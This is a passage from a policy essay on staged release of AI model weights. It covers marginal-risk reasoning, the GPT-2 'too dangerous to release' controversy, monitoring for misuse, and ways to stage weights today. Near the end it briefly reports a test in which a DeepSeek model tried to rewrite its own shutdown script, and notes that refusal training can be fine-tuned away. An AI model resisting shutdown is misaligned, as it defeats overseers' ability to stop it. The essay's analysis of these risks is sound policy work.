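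Two years of meetings led to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which acknowledged that the field still had no consensus. Its six voluntary recommendations were for researchers to write more about the possible consequences of their work, for managers to consider those consequences earlier and praise people who spotted problems, and for conferences to review papers for risk. None was for developers to stage their releases or coordinate the timing. By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, and the companies that might have needed a common schedule for publishing weights were mostly not publishing the weights of their best models.

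### How marginal risk unravels staging

The Grover team argued that publishing would do little harm. Its argument was about marginal risk, the harm that one more release adds. OpenAI reasoned the same way about the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and about gpt-oss in 2025. Marginal risk is the right thing to consider for a single decision, since abusers may already have a model that serves them equally well.

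This reasoning causes trouble when several developers follow it. Suppose three developers have equally capable, unreleased models. The first model released would cause 100 units of harm over the next year. The second would add 10, because most abusers would already have what they need, and the third would add 2. The developers disagree about how much harm the benefits of publishing would justify.

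| Developer | Most harm it would accept | Harm if it published first | Harm its release adds after the others | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 100 | 100 | Publishes first |
| B | 40 | 100 | 10 | Publishes second |
| C | 5 | 100 | 2 | Publishes third |

B and C would both have withheld their models if A had not published. Once A publishes, B and C can each publish without exceeding their own limits. A's decision therefore leads to a total of 112 units of harm, which is more than B or C would have accepted.

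B can publish before A does. If B is confident that A will publish in a month, doing so adds about 8 units of harm for that month and about 9 over the rest of the year, well below B's limit of 40. A rumour that a rival is about to publish can therefore have nearly the same effect as a release, even if the rumour is false.

A developer partway through a staged release is in C's position. It has withheld its strongest model to prevent harm, but after a rival's release, withholding it can no longer prevent most of that harm. The remaining steps then achieve little, however carefully planned. This is roughly what happened to OpenAI in autumn 2019.

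This reasoning also allows total harm to grow gradually. If each new model is slightly stronger than the last and adds 10 units of harm, a developer who accepts up to 15 units per release will approve every one. After ten releases, total harm has risen by 100 units, though no developer has exceeded their limit.

The argument is weaker because models are rarely interchangeable. Solaiman and colleagues noted that Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but that GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. They said it was unclear how to compare the two. CTRL gave a propagandist more control than either. A developer that justifies a release by pointing to a rival's model of the same size may therefore underestimate how much its own model adds to the risk of misuse.

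The benefits shrink as the harms do, because a third open model of equal ability gives users little they lacked. A developer weighing only the public good might therefore not publish it. But publishing still brings the developer customers and a reputation, so the falling risk tends to affect the decision more than the falling benefit.

### Competition among open-weight developers since 2023

This explanation does not fit GPT-3. For two years after OpenAI announced it, the other organisations that had trained models of that size kept them private, so no rival's release put pressure on OpenAI. Competition became a much stronger obstacle to staged release in 2023, when companies began competing to publish the best weights.

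Meta released Llama 2 that July, after the leak of its predecessor. In September Mistral, a French start-up only a few months old, introduced its first model by posting a download link on social media. By 2025 releases were coming close together. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 on 11 July, Alibaba followed with a new version of its large Qwen3 model on 21 July, Z.ai published GLM-4.5 on 28 July, and OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August after delaying it for more tests. If Moonshot had waited three months, Kimi K2 would have competed with the other three models from the start.

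The developers have different reasons for hurrying. Chinese companies want foreign customers, many of whom would rather not send their data to servers in China but will run a downloaded model on their own servers. Publishing the weights also helps developers that are short of processors, because other companies can run the model on theirs. A young company like Mistral can become known cheaply by releasing a good free model. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it can earn money when customers run its open models on its cloud, much as Google hoped to gain from the copying of GPT-2 in 2019.

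A three-month wait would put a new open model behind its competitors by roughly three-quarters of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month gap that Epoch AI reported between open and closed models in May 2026 was about as large as that whole difference. If that gap holds steady, the best open models are improving as fast as the closed ones, so a model that matched the best open weights when its developer finished it would be three months behind them at release. Programmers choosing a model to build on would have little reason to pick it. The developer could recover part of the loss by selling access through an API in the meantime, but customers who want to run a model themselves would go elsewhere.

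Waiting would also protect the public less than it did in 2019, when OpenAI was withholding a model that nobody else had published, at least until August. If a developer held back an ordinary open-weight model in 2026, a rival would probably publish something as good within weeks. Only a developer whose model was well ahead of every other open model could still prevent much harm by waiting, and it would give up the most valuable lead.

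All six companies that held back in 2019 and early 2020 have since published model weights. AI21 offers its Jamba models for download on Hugging Face, Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and Google publishes Gemma but keeps its strongest models to itself. If every open-weight developer agreed to wait three months, none would lose ground to the others, but all would fall further behind the closed models. The informal cooperation of 2019 involved a handful of organisations that expected to wait only until OpenAI had finished. An agreement now would have to include competitors in China, Europe and the United States and apply to every new model.

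## The charge of hype

Coverage of GPT-2 gave Nvidia and other companies reason to fear bad press about language models. Wired called it "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and a Guardian headline told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had wanted headlines like these and accused it of presenting a routine result as a threat to get attention.

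Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described OpenAI as the first major research group known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. Other developers therefore had only one example to learn from, and they saw researchers mock it. If withholding a model led to mockery, that might help explain why so few developers followed OpenAI's example.

### What the critics said

OpenAI built GPT-2 by scaling up the design of its previous model about tenfold. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), a blog post that Zeus News reproduces, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called it good work of a kind that dozens of laboratories could have produced within a month or two. Another researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the best previous score for predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8.

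Critics also thought OpenAI had not shown that the model was dangerous. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent (2019) of The Verge that people who make fake news rarely struggle to write it, because they mostly paste together pieces of other stories. Fluent text would not get a spammer past most filters either, since these also check things like the sender's internet address and recent activity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of possible misuses but no rigorous assessment of the risks.

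Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) that even OpenAI's hand-picked samples were too muddled for a propagandist to use directly. In the best-known sample, about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the animals seem to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second.

Critics who thought the model was neither new nor dangerous reasoned that OpenAI must have had another motive for the warning. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter and accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton thought OpenAI might be sincerely worried, but said it had a record of using its blog to win wide coverage for immature work. The New York Times had once covered OpenAI's finding that a program learns the wrong behavior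 if it is rewarded for the wrong thing.

The way OpenAI briefed the press added to the suspicion. It sent selected journalists material under embargo until 14 February and let a few of them try the full model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote that he knew of no researchers who had seen the full model, and concluded, "Yes, they intentionally blew it up." According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* (2019), the email to journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing AI models in general. Headline writers combined the two into a story about one dangerous model.

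Anandkumar also told Vincent that withholding the model put academics at a big disadvantage. EFF worried more about the precedent, fearing that OpenAI had made secrecy respectable. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and a culture of openness gives them a reason to publish anyway. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Nobody could issue a fix for fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model.

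EFF's fear came partly true, since the leading American companies now withhold the weights of their best models. But OpenAI's commercial reasons for doing so did not depend on the example of GPT-2.

### The replies

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, used test scores to answer the charge that GPT-2 was nothing special. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), he wrote that GPT-2 had cut the best perplexity (lower is better) on LAMBADA, a test that uses long passages, from 99 to 8.6, or about 91%. People score between 1 and 2. The Twitter joke mentioned only the Wikipedia test, where the best perplexity had dropped from 18.3 to 17.48, or about 4%.

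Zelikman accepted that the method was not new, which he took to be the specialists' main criticism. Novelty affects how much scientific credit OpenAI deserved, but it has little bearing on how dangerous the model was, because a model's usefulness to a propagandist depends on what it can write.

Jeremy Howard made a similar point the day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). A co-founder of the research group fast.ai, he had helped develop the techniques behind models like GPT-2 and had been warning for some time that people could misuse them. He argued that the academic reaction missed the point. He wrote that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by the model, and that it had taken a working demonstration to make people listen to the warnings.

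He then set out a case for releasing the model, because he thought nobody had yet made one that engaged with OpenAI's reasoning. He estimated that someone could train a copy in a month on rented computers for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Withholding the weights would therefore give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, which Howard thought was worth having. He compared releasing a model without warning to a zero-day attack, in which an attacker exploits a software flaw before anyone has had time to fix it.

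A foreign government trying to swing an election could easily find $100,000, but many of the small groups that might help to counter it could not. Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard answered, "Frankly, I don't know." Releasing it would bring misuse sooner, but withholding it would leave fewer defences.

The argument about defences holds only if studying a dangerous tool helps defenders more than attackers. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) traces this idea to computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads the software's maker to fix it for everyone, and argues that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI. The doctoral researcher who interviewed OpenAI's staff asked Rowan Zellers, who had led the work on Grover, why releasing a fake-news generator along with its detector was any safer than giving the public 1,000 machine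 guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers said he would not give everyone machine guns, but would let researchers study them. This is an argument for a gated release, which would also have addressed much of the critics' complaint about access.

Zhang favored openness for a different reason. He thought society copes with deceptive technologies by learning about them, just as people stopped trusting photographs once they knew Photoshop made them easy to fake. Zelikman replied that people can manage without trusting photographs, but rely on language for almost everything they tell one another. If a forum filled with convincing fake users, it might have to verify everyone's identity to survive.

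The defenders had less to say about OpenAI's motives. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had been an intern at OpenAI, explained in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019) that alarming stories could make OpenAI better known, make its safety work look more valuable and bring in donations. He could not rule out this motive. He believed OpenAI because he knew many of the people there, but readers who did not know them lacked that reason to trust it. He thought the question OpenAI had raised deserved an answer whatever its motives, and that students who saw famous researchers joke about the question would learn not to take it seriously.

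Brundage, then at OpenAI, told Vincent that people should separate what OpenAI had said from what others had said about it. He conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished more clearly between GPT-2 and the broader class of systems it was worried about. He and his colleague Amanda Askell also discussed the release with Anandkumar and two other researchers in Charrington's podcast episode *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019).

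OpenAI wanted attention. It was trying to warn the public, which requires publicity, and Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, recalled wanting to frame the discussion before Google did. OpenAI would have briefed journalists whether it was sincerely alarmed or promoting itself, so its later conduct is better evidence of its motives. It had its headlines by the end of February, and if it had wanted nothing else, it would have had little reason to spend the rest of the year on monitoring and reports. Still, briefing journalists before scientists was a mistake even if OpenAI was sincere, because it needed other researchers to adopt its norms.

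### Claiming danger without claiming credit

The doctoral researcher identified a deeper difficulty that better handling of the press would not have removed. To justify a staged release, a developer has to say not only that the model could do harm but also that it can do something important that no available model can. Scientists claim credit for discoveries in much the same terms. Lipton found OpenAI's decision puzzling because it made sense only if OpenAI's technology was somehow special, and he did not think it was.

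AI researchers were especially likely to take a claim that a model was dangerous as a boast. Progress in the field usually comes in small steps spread over many papers, so it is hard to say which step made a technology dangerous. University researchers also resented the big industrial laboratories, which they thought won more than their share of citations through better marketing. A PhD student at Berkeley told the doctoral researcher about usually having to ask whether his own work had achieved anything, which made him sceptical of other people's advances until he could test them himself.

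Withholding a model prevents most people from testing it. But the Berkeley student pointed out, with a laugh, that once everyone has used a public model enough to establish that people can misuse it, "it's too late".

The need to claim something new also affects which dangers a developer talks about. OpenAI warned mainly about text generation, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead. A government could also use a language model to sort through people's messages, but Google's BERT, already public, was about as good at that kind of task, so withholding GPT-2 would have done little to prevent surveillance. OpenAI therefore had most reason to warn about the ability that most impressed people, which made the warning sound even more like an advertisement.

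Other researchers also worried that OpenAI's publicity could hurt them. Many feared an "AI winter", a collapse in funding after the technology fails to live up to expectations. One compared overstating AI's progress to running up credit card debt that the whole industry would have to repay. Researchers were much more willing to tell the public that AI systems were unreliable than that they were improving dangerously fast.

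One way to answer the charge of hype is to have someone without a stake in the model confirm the danger. Researchers at Cornell later measured how credible readers found GPT-2's articles, but OpenAI had no such results to publish in February. If OpenAI had waited for them, EFF would have found it harder to complain about the missing risk assessment, though some researchers would probably still have thought OpenAI was boasting.

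### Quieter warnings

The criticism may have improved the GPT-2 release before it discouraged anyone from repeating the approach. In February EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model, and Zhang wanted it to commit to a release date if it thought a delay was necessary. The staged release and research partnerships that OpenAI announced in May partly met both requests, though OpenAI may already have been planning them.

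By August, some of the remaining criticism was about the publicity. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had itself held back the largest version of Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's attempt to design a gradual release process, but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI released GPT-3 with very little fanfare. It had delayed the paper and deliberately made it dull, and it published no blog post. The authors announced the paper on Twitter, where the lead author wrote that larger models could often perform language tasks given a prompt and a few examples. The paper discussed the model's weaknesses, but it also reported that readers generally could not tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. This was stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had offered for GPT-2 in February 2019.

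Cameron linked both the delay and the dullness to concerns about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. OpenAI probably did not want to encourage other laboratories to race towards it by advertising how much a bigger model could do. If so, an alarming announcement would have been a bad idea even if everyone had applauded the one for GPT-2. Ridicule may also have taught OpenAI to stop issuing public warnings, and nothing in Cameron's account rules that out.

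Once GPT-3 had customers, OpenAI could not keep it out of public attention for long. In July, early users of the API began posting examples of what the model could do, and those of it writing working code spread furthest. A doctoral researcher collected about 63,000 tweets mentioning GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. Nearly two months after the GPT-3 paper came out, the rate rose from almost nothing to about 900 tweets every three hours.

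OpenAI also released CLIP in stages, with little publicity. The criticism of GPT-2 may therefore have changed how much OpenAI publicized its caution, but it did not stop the company from staging releases.

The episode gave other developers reasons both to publish and to withhold. Connor Leahy, the student who decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, described the field's rule as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". Companies had more to fear from alarming headlines, which helped persuade Nvidia to withhold its largest model six months after its own research director, Anandkumar, had condemned OpenAI for doing the same. Developers could avoid both mockery and alarm by keeping a model private and saying little about it. A staged release is harder to do quietly because the developer publishes each version and has to give some reason for holding back the next, though OpenAI more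 or less managed it with CLIP.

Releasing a model also attracts attention. A researcher who had trained a large language model with a colleague in 2019 recalled years later that they had planned to release it as a kind of "GPT-2.5", until friends at OpenAI pressed them to keep the weights closed. The researcher did not resent this, because the main value of a release would have been publicity, which their blog post had already brought them.

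### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" spread through headlines and jokes, though OpenAI's announcement had not used it to describe GPT-2. Within days, Vincent reported, AI researchers were joking to one another that they had made an amazing breakthrough but that the results were too dangerous to share.

The joke worked better after OpenAI published the full model and no disaster followed. In 2022, a blogger used the phrase as the title of a post about GPT-2. By March 2025, Brundage was complaining that even OpenAI treated its caution over GPT-2 as outdated.

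In April 2026 people began sharing a February 2019 Slate article about GPT-2 again, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not offer it to the public. Anthropic restricted access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). This was staged access, since Anthropic was not proposing to publish the weights at all, but few people comparing it with GPT-2 dwelt on the difference.

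Journalists noticed that some of the same people had issued both warnings. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) pointed to Jack Clark, who had defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director and had since co-founded Anthropic. *Mythical monster* (2026) pointed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who as OpenAI's research director in 2019 had insisted that the world needed time to prepare. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, wrote that the industry had "come full circle". Clark and Amodei had seen what happened to OpenAI's warning, but the memory was evidently not enough to deter them from issuing another.

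Anthropic also had much better evidence. It described specific flaws that Mythos had found, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos was the only model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution to be warranted this time.

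Within months Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. Researchers again complained that a safety measure was getting in the way of their work. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes their anger on learning that Anthropic had limited the model's help with some AI research without telling users. Anthropic quickly changed the system to notify them.

Even independent testing did not persuade everyone that the warning about Mythos was sincere. In a June 2026 Hacker News discussion of the 2022 article about GPT-2, one commenter argued that caution had been more reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew what a fluent text generator would do, and called the claim that Mythos was dangerous a marketing gimmick. Another asked what kind of warning a laboratory could publish that people would accept as genuine, and a third thought publishing one was "almost impossible".

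## No misuse was observed

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it had not found anyone using the smaller versions for the propaganda, spam or impersonation it had warned about. This could have helped to end staged release, since OpenAI might have decided that it had been too careful and could relax with its next model, and other developers might have seen the method as protection against a danger that did not exist.

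### What the monitoring found

OpenAI wrote on the day of the release that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss whether GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, but had seen nobody write code or instructions for doing it. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted most of the earlier talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May. Those discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and only a few had publicly announced explicit plans.

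OpenAI cautioned that it could not be aware of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. Governments and sophisticated criminal groups remained the hardest to observe. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say what for.

OpenAI also knew by then that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings, and the four models each produced propaganda that mostly kept to the intended ideology. Grover's detector recognised few of these texts as machine-written. OpenAI's new detector identified ordinary GPT-2 output with about 95% accuracy, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The case for releasing the full model therefore depended on nobody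 having misused GPT-2 yet, or on the full model adding little to what was already public.

### The credibility scores

OpenAI's evidence that the full model added little came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. They took the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and OpenAI had each of the three larger models continue it 300 times. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 10.

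The averages, from the smallest of the three models to the largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it to be with more readers. The full model's best stories were also somewhat better, which matters because a propagandist can generate many stories and publish only the best. Nineteen readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the next size down.

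The small final increase made OpenAI "more inclined to release" the full model, but it did not suggest that either of the two largest models was harmless. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the text.

In August, similar research had made OpenAI "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In that experiment, 72% of one group had found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI nevertheless released the 774-million-parameter model the same day, so by November the full model had to be compared with that one. Releasing the models in small steps had made the full release easier to justify, because the full model scored 0.19 points higher than the 774-million-parameter model but 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model.

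### What nine months of monitoring could show

The lack of observed misuse most obviously suggests that the caution was unnecessary. Several critics had said in February that people who spread fake news have no trouble writing it, and OpenAI found nothing to contradict them in nine months of monitoring. It could also mean that OpenAI monitored too little to learn much.

The second reading has some support from inside OpenAI, whose staff described the release to Toby Shevlane, a doctoral researcher. In Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Cameron recalled a colleague on the policy team pointing out in April 2019 that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions. Robin said that AI researchers had no idea how someone might use such a model to, for example, topple a government in East Africa, so OpenAI was consulting experts on disinformation.

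Finding no misuse is strong evidence of its absence only if the monitoring was likely to detect it. Suppose there was a 50% chance that someone was seriously misusing GPT-2, and that OpenAI had a 20% chance of noticing if so. The chance of misuse that goes unnoticed is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and the chance of no misuse is 50%. OpenAI finds nothing in both cases, so the probability of misuse after it finds nothing is 40/90, or about 44%. Nine months of work would have lowered the probability by only six percentage points. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of noticing, the probability would fall to about 9%.

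These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of noticing misuse by amateurs on public forums was probably above 20%, and the chance may have been lower for a government's hackers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from amateurs was less immediate than they had thought.

OpenAI was also mostly watching people use the weaker models. The 774-million-parameter model had been public for only eleven weeks, and OpenGPT-2, the students' copy of the full model, for slightly less. If there was little misuse before then, that may be partly because OpenAI had withheld the models most suited to it.

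Some researchers thought better monitoring could fix this. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* acknowledged in 2021 that staged release may not reveal every use of a model. It suggested that a neutral board, rather than the developer, should choose who gets early access, so that a wider range of people would try the model. Outside auditors would also have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

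### OpenAI became stricter

Seven months after reporting that it had observed no misuse of GPT-2, OpenAI released GPT-3 less freely, offering it only through an API and publishing no weights. This suggests that the finding had not reassured OpenAI about language models in general.

OpenAI kept even the smallest GPT-3 models private, although what it learned about GPT-2 applied almost directly to them. It could argue that those findings were of little use for the largest GPT-3 model, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, but that would not explain why it withheld the small ones. OpenAI later released CLIP in stages, so it had not concluded that staging was a waste of effort.

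The finding that no misuse had been observed was only one reason for publishing the full GPT-2. Other developers had already published comparable models. Solaiman and colleagues also pointed to good uses of the smaller versions, such as correcting grammar and completing code, which gave them confidence that a larger model would bring more benefits.

### The misuse OpenAI found later

The API let OpenAI monitor the use of GPT-3 directly, and the company soon found misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring mainly around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, which it had emphasized less in its plans.

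OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A trial that allowed longer texts showed that the limits made little difference to how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater risk. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

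This casts some doubt on the 2019 finding, because someone searching extremist forums for propagandists could easily have missed a person selling quack medicine. But people may not have misused GPT-2 in the same ways, since GPT-3 wrote much better and needed no technical skill to use. OpenAI did not say what share of its users the hundreds represented, or how many others it might have missed.

OpenAI responded by widening access to the API. It ended the waiting list in November 2021, after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The amount of misuse cannot explain both this decision and the earlier one to complete GPT-2's release, because OpenAI had found almost no misuse of GPT-2 and a good deal on the API. OpenAI could tolerate some abusers on the API because it could remove them. Finding misuse therefore gave OpenAI a reason to prefer an API to staged release,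 and finding almost none with GPT-2 had not been enough to make it publish GPT-3's weights.

### Other developers

The finding may still have made staged release less attractive to other developers, but it came too late to influence the main rival releases of 2019. The full Grover, Salesforce's CTRL and Google's T5 were all public by the end of October.

Google and Microsoft still withheld the weights of Meena and Turing-NLG in early 2020, soon after this finding. Meta published most of its OPT models in 2022, mainly arguing that researchers needed access. That argument would have applied whether or not anyone had misused GPT-2.

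The finding could have influenced some developers without appearing in their announcements, since developers do not always give all their reasons. OpenAI could not point to an attack it had prevented or a danger that had made it change its schedule, so another developer considering the same method would have seen nine months of delay, a lot of criticism and no clear benefit. The lack of a visible benefit probably mattered more than whether GPT-2 was harmless, because a delay that prevented misuse would also have left no misuse to observe.

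### Jack Clark's second thoughts

Five years after the announcement, Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy team, reviewed the company's predictions in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. The effects also seemed less serious than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been mass-producing low-quality writing for money, which OpenAI had not listed.

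This is better evidence than the 2019 monitoring that GPT-2 itself did little harm, because it covers the years when anyone could download the full model. But it cannot rule out secret use by governments, and Clark judged the effects of language models only up to June 2024, more than two years before Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few organisations have OpenAI's skill and money. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made language models very easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a simple interface could let unskilled people misuse the models, and that the timing was hard to predict. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had not run an experiment to support each of its warnings. It had tested whether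 readers believed machine-written news, for example, but not whether GPT-2 could help someone impersonate another person online.

He suspected that the slow release had encouraged copying, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Two cases give this some support. Connor Leahy, the German undergraduate who tried to copy GPT-2, found the secrecy exciting. According to Shevlane, the Brown University students who published OpenGPT-2 had wanted to study GPT-2 itself, and built their own after failing to get access. But if OpenAI had published the full model in February, there would have been fewer copies mainly because everyone would already have had the original. Even if the delay led to more copies, it may still have kept a full-size model out of circulation for six months.

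Clark also argued that lasting control would have been impossible. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at no more than $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024. This drop in cost is a strong objection to withholding a model permanently, but OpenAI had wanted to withhold GPT-2 for only a few months.

By 2024 he had become wary of policies based on confident predictions of harm, including proposals to make it harder to deploy large open models. He still stood by one recommendation from the original GPT-2 announcement, that governments should systematically track what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

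## Whether weight staging could return

In December 2026 DeepSeek, a leading publisher of open weights, moved partway back towards staged release. It had published the weights of its R1 model on the same day it opened the API. Under a new policy, it must consider a phased rollout before publishing the weights of some of its strongest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

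A developer could stage the release of its weights today by publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It could also offer the full model through an API and publish the weights after a period of monitoring, or give the weights to a few approved organisations before anyone else.

| What comes first | What the developer could learn before the next step | What would most easily spoil it |
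|---|---|---|
| Smaller versions for everyone | How the public uses and alters downloaded weights | A dangerous ability that only the largest version has |
| The full model through an API | What people ask the strongest model to do | Attackers who wait for the weights, or a rival's release |
| The full weights for approved holders | What the strongest model can do without its safeguards | A leak |

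### Smaller versions first

A developer that publishes a small version can learn what people do with weights on their own machines, which it could not learn from its API records. OpenAI learned this way that hobbyists were steering image generators with CLIP. Many developers could start staging releases immediately. Alibaba, Google and Nvidia, for example, already make open-weight models in several sizes, so they would only have to hold back the larger ones.

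Size has become a poor guide to danger because some harms need only a small model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, reviewed the risks of open weights in 2024. According to *Policy Approaches*, part of its report, people use open models with well under 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. Ten billion parameters was the agency's threshold for a model that might pose serious risks. A developer that released such a model in stages would allow this harm at the first stage.

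Other dangers may be almost absent from one version and serious in the next. The British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed, has 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and a model had to get each one right at the first attempt, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would complete the attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 97% it would complete about 38% of its attacks, and at 99% about 72%. A developer that spent three months watching people use the 90% model would see very few successful attacks, and could easily conclude that the 99% model was safe. Real models can retry a failed step, which makes the jump less sharp.

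A developer can also make a weaker version of a model by restricting what it does instead of shrinking it. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax announced M4, which has 2.7 trillion parameters. MiniMax said that in testing M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks, found serious flaws in open-source software and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and planned to provide them separately to a few Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

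M4 resembles GPT-2 in that MiniMax is withholding a stronger version from the public because of the risk. But Ma mentions no plan to publish that version if people use the weaker one harmlessly. How long the restriction would last after someone downloads the weights depends on how MiniMax imposed it. If the company trained M4 to refuse certain requests, someone with the weights could train it to comply again. Adding an ability the model never learned would be harder.

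### An API first and the weights later

Anthony Barrett, who commented on the American review, proposed that developers planning to publish weights should first offer the model in a more controlled way. They would publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over "a sufficient time period" and they were confident they could manage the risks.

Any company that both runs a hosted service and publishes weights could stage its weights, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Mistral. These companies would lose less by waiting than OpenAI did in 2019, because they could charge for access to their strongest model in the meantime, as xAI does before it publishes its old models.

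The record from an API would cover a somewhat different product from the download, which lacks the filters that run on the company's servers. When Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews. Three months without incident on the API might therefore provide little evidence that the weights are safe, unless the developer also used the time to test the model without filters and to fine-tune it as an attacker would.

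Attackers may also avoid the API and wait for the weights, and a rival may publish an equivalent model first. Hugging Face (2024) told the American review that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. Hosting a model can also help rivals catch up, since they can distill it by training their own models on its answers. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill its Claude models.

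A developer might also never release the weights, since it would lose money by giving away a model that customers are paying for. It could guard against this by announcing in advance how long it would monitor the model and what findings would stop it from publishing the weights.

### Approved holders first

Researchers who hold the full weights can try everything the public will be able to try later. They can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model for a dangerous task and study how it works inside. Outside testers seldom have that much freedom. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), warns that these testers often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable.

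Any developer could set up such a group from universities, security companies and government institutes. The main danger is a leak, which ended Meta's attempt with LLaMA after about a week. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights during the trial, the chance of at least one leak among four holders, the number of partners OpenAI had for GPT-2, is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. With 50 holders, it is about 39%. A larger group would find more problems, but a leak that made the later steps pointless would also be much more likely.

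A developer could let outsiders modify a copy of the model on the developer's own computers without letting them download the weights. This would avoid most of the risk of a leak, but it would be closer to a thorough safety test than to a release.

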